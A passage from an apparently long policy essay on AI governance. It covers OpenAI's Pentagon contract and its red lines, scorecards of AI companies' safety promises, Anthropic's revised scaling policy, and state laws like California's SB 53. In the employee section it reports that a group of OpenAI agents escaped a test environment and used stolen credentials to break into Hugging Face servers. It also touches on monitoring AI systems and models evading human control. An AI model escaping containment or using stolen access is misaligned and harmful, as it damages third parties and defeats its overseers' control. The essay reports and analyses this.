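In San Francisco, the government appealed Lin's temporary order of March 26, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

### What OpenAI's contract adds to the law

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, gives the main terms of the deal and lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The Intercept (2026) reported that Altman negotiated additions after critics called the wording vague. OpenAI published the additions on March 2.

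| Published term | Does it bind beyond existing law and Pentagon policy? | If the law or policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | No, it applies only where another rule already does | The limit appears to change with the policy |
| Autonomous systems must pass the tests in Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023" | No | The date suggests that the 2023 version still applies |
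| Intelligence work must comply with the Constitution and listed laws, orders and directives | No | Unclear, because these terms mostly carry no date |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data (added March 2) | Probably yes, for purchased data | The wording on purchased data should survive |
| No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Yes | A new agreement can lift it |
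| Cloud-only access, with filters that OpenAI runs and updates | Yes | OpenAI keeps control for as long as the contract lasts |

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal rule on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban weapons that pick and attack targets on their own. It also requires realistic testing, and a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

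The weapons clause is weaker than it first appears because it applies only where some rule "requires human control". The directive calls for appropriate human judgment, and the Pentagon could satisfy that standard by having a commander launch a weapon that later chooses its own target. Pentagon lawyers could argue that no rule requires human control over the final choice of target and that the clause therefore forbids nothing.

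The directive is also an internal rule, because the Pentagon wrote it and can rewrite it. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording supports this for the testing requirement, which names a dated version of the directive. The clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. Another clause might settle whether later changes to that policy would apply, but OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract.

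OpenAI relies more on engineering. It argues that cloud-only access keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would have to carry its own copy of the model. This argument is reasonable for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. It is less convincing for a system in which a model in a data center selects targets and sends a list to weapons that need no further instructions.

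The March additions to OpenAI's contract tightened its surveillance terms by forbidding deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data, which the government considers lawful. The Constitution generally requires a warrant for searches, but agencies have taken the view that they may buy personal data from commercial brokers without one. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use.

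The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap, however, because officials could call it unintentional when they collect Americans' messages while targeting foreigners under Section 702. The exclusion of the NSA closes some of this gap, but OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" the exclusion, and it does not appear in the contract language the company published.

Anthropic's bans applied regardless of what the law or Pentagon policy required, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI accepted weaker wording and kept more technical control. If its filters work on a classified system and its cleared staff can follow up on what the filters flag, OpenAI might catch breaches that Anthropic would have missed. OpenAI claims that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It has not published how many staff will do the checking, what they may read,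 or whether they may report a violation outside the Pentagon.

That control could also expose OpenAI to the supply chain law. The D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's ability to shape future versions of Claude as a power to "manipulate" a product. OpenAI can also change its filters while the system is in use, which seems a clearer example of that power. The Pentagon has agreed to this arrangement, but if the two sides later disagreed about what a filter should block, the secretary would have a precedent for treating the filter as a security risk.

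### Who should decide

The Pentagon's central argument is about democracy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, which he said belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) makes a narrower claim in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

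The practical side of this argument has some force. Michael said that in a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Few commanders would accept that arrangement in a crisis. In July, Justice Department lawyers added that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). A military that buys from several companies might also have to follow a different list of forbidden uses for each.

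Amodei agreed in his reply that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his account the company was declining to sell a product for two uses it considered unsafe or undemocratic, and the government could buy from another company. A supplier has no veto if the customer has alternatives, and Hegseth said there were many. The objection that a supplier's limits amount to a veto would be harder to answer if only one company made a model good enough for the work, or if every company imposed the same ban.

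The appeal to elected government also leaves out Congress and the courts. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers first decide what is lawful. They may read a statute broadly, as the FBI's overseers did more than once, and if the use is classified, voters and judges may never hear of it. But Hegseth's argument also counts against the companies, because nobody elected Amodei or Altman, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all loosened their limits without asking the public.

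A statute would answer both objections. If Congress banned a use, contracts that allow "any lawful use" would no longer permit it, and no company would need a say over operations. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers without a court order, but the Senate did not vote on it. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using AI to kill without human authorization, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons.

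Company limits could weaken the case for such a law, much as Levi's guidelines weakened the case for an FBI charter. A senator who hears that OpenAI's contract already forbids domestic surveillance may see less need for the law. A contract also covers only one supplier's product, and the Pentagon can switch suppliers or build its own.

Congress would still have to decide who checks the logs. Anthropic could not see them, and OpenAI has not published what its staff may read. The Pentagon's inspector general is one candidate, though Trump dismissed the previous inspector general.

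## AI companies' promises about themselves, scored

An AI company that breaks a promise to test its models carefully, or to guard them against thieves, usually answers to nobody. Researchers have responded with scorecards that compare companies' promises with what the companies publish. The most detailed scorecard found public evidence that 16 companies had done about half of what they promised the White House. But scorers who rely on public documents cannot tell a broken promise from one that a company keeps without saying so, and they can miss a promise that the company has since rewritten. Anthropic rewrote its best-known promise in February 2026. State laws have begun to punish some broken promises, but companies remain free to change what they promise.

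### How one promise gets a score

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. For example, they promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

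*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and sets out what evidence would earn a yes. It counts only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two team members separately marked all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the remaining 24 percent by discussion.

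One question was about spies and disloyal staff. The companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program", as good as the protection for their most valuable trade secrets. To earn the point, a company needed a public document showing that it ran such a program for its own models or AI services.

| Company | Point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Its safety policy indicated that it had an insider risk program |
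| Amazon | No | The scorers found nothing specific to its main model, Nova |
| Salesforce | No | It sells insider threat detection to customers, but no document clearly showed that it protects its own AI this way |
| Palantir | Yes | The scorers did not think it developed frontier models, so they gave it the point by default |

The other 12 companies, including OpenAI and Google, did not get the point.

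A company that didn't get the point may have no such program, or it may have one and not disclose it, which would be sensible because a description could help a spy avoid it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so silence about the other seven breaks no promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think it fair to judge companies by their disclosures, because the companies made the promises in public and say they favor transparency.

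A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Anthropic earned its point for its own written policy, which does not show that the program was robust or ever caught anyone. The Justice Department's inspector general could read the FBI's files, but the scorers had only what each company chose to publish.

### What the companies could show

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

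Default points make some of these scores hard to interpret. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them, averaging 92 percent, but half of the 16 companies made no models that generate audio or images, and most of those got the points automatically. Palantir got seven of its 14 points on questions that the scorers thought did not apply to it. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 23 percent, or 17 percent without Palantir's default points.

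Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

Even a perfect score would not show that a promise had changed what a company did, and many of the points are weak evidence of such a change. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments.

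Other scorers grade the text of a company's safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. This method can reveal a weak promise, which the White House scorecard could not, but a company could score well and then ignore its policy.

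In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers grade companies on their safety practices more broadly. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, which came last, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the method penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for some criteria, since a company cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers, but customers can also remove safeguards from a model they download. The institute is itself an advocacy group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, later signed a public statement against Anthropic, one of the companies it grades.

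### Rewriting the promise to pause

Anthropic's point for insider threats also shows how a scorecard can miss a policy change. In May 2025 the company amended a footnote so that its next, stricter security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the footnote had made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A scorer asking whether the company has an insider program would still answer yes.

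The footnote belonged to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules Anthropic first published in September 2023 for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each one required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

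On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military uses of Claude, Anthropic dropped this commitment. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer, and that if one paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

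An Anthropic board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying" itself "to the mast", according to Semafor. Anthropic argues that a company in a race, unlike Ulysses, needs to be able to use its judgment later, because it cannot know in advance what its rivals will do. But competition is also the temptation that a promise to pause was supposed to help the company resist.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay a model in two situations. Both apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

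- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their safeguards before going ahead.

Neither rule applies if several companies are close together and one is careless, and Anthropic gave that kind of race as its reason for the change. Anthropic also decides which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

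In exchange, the company took on new duties to disclose. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals, not "hard commitments". Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has blacked out important parts of the public version. About once a year, a third party must check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

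A change to the policy requires a proposal from the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy, and the board's approval. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to protect the company's public mission, but the trust cannot veto changes. According to Anthropic's published log (2026), the company revised the policy seven times in the policy's first 32 months. By comparison, attorneys general made three major revisions to the FBI's investigative rules in 32 years. Several of Anthropic's changes were minor, and one, in April 2026, strengthened an outside check by giving the trust the power to request external reviews and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

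The log also includes a small violation that led to a rule change. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days past its three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse, then extended the interval to six months, saying the short deadline had caused rushed tests. That may well be true, but a gap between tests that would have broken the original rule would now pass an audit.

### The case against the change

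On November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the center's announcement listed the February change and Anthropic's lobbying to weaken safety bills among its charges.

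It is unfair to say Anthropic made the February change "quietly", since it published the new text with an explanation and kept the old versions online. The stronger criticism is about the effect of every company reasoning this way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Anthropic's account of the race implies the same cycle, and the company's answer is that governments should set the rules for all developers.

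OpenAI had already moved in the same direction. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, to allow itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Meta had also dropped an earlier ban on military uses, as the other three companies had.

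Anthropic then appears to have gone beyond what its revised policy required. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

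Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the promise. The announcement came 12 days after the statement, but nobody outside the company can say whether the criticism had any influence. Rivals and the public can rely less on a voluntary delay than on a commitment, because Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes.

### Employees as a check

Employees can see things that scorers cannot, and some have objected publicly. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Resigning draws attention, but it also leaves the company without one of the people most likely to object next time.

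A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute arose from an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job.

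Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say what the information was. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers' letter says he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material.

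Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages and how OpenAI treated similar lapses.

The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up, whichever side is right. The three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If the dismissals halved each person's chance of reporting a breach in the earlier illustration with 30 people, the chance of at least one report would fall from 45 percent to 26 percent.

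Anthropic's policy promises staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and contracts that don't stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But the company investigates the reports itself. It would also still have confidentiality rules, and OpenAI gave breaking such rules as the reason for its dismissals.

### From promise to law

Levi's guidelines helped remove the pressure for an FBI charter, but the AI companies' voluntary policies seem to have encouraged legislation. GovAI describes the policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

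Since January 2026, SB 53 has required companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and they may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies are therefore legally bound to follow their own rules, while no statute required the FBI to follow Levi's guidelines.

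The law also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or a colleague with power to act. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the protection would probably not cover a dispute like Korbak's.

New York built its act on California's. From January 2027, developers above the same revenue threshold must publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state. How much the audits reveal will depend partly on who chooses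 and pays the auditors, as it did with Gujarat's factories.

Under SB 53, the company still writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law raises the penalty for violating a rule and the chance of detection, but makes rewriting the rule barely any harder. The earlier model therefore predicts that companies will rewrite their rules more and violate them less.

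Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which fits that prediction but is weak evidence for it. The company gave competition as its reason, and it handles the state's requirements in separate compliance documents, so the promise may never have been enforceable. The drawback of separate documents is that a company can put its ambitious promises in the ones no state enforces. But if every promise were enforceable, companies might make fewer of them, as the Supreme Court majority in *Caceres* feared agencies would.

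SB 53 covers a company's internal use of its models, but only for catastrophic risks. The company's framework must address those risks, including the risk that a model evades human control, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. "Catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An executive who used an unreleased model to compile files on the company's critics would probably not violate SB 53.

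In its policy, Anthropic recognizes that a company's leaders may be part of the danger. It recommends that developers of the most capable models have an internal usage policy, with controls that even the chief executive cannot bypass. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Once its models reach that level, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by staff and by other AI systems. An outside expert would review a published report on the findings, but the policy does not promise the expert access to the logs.
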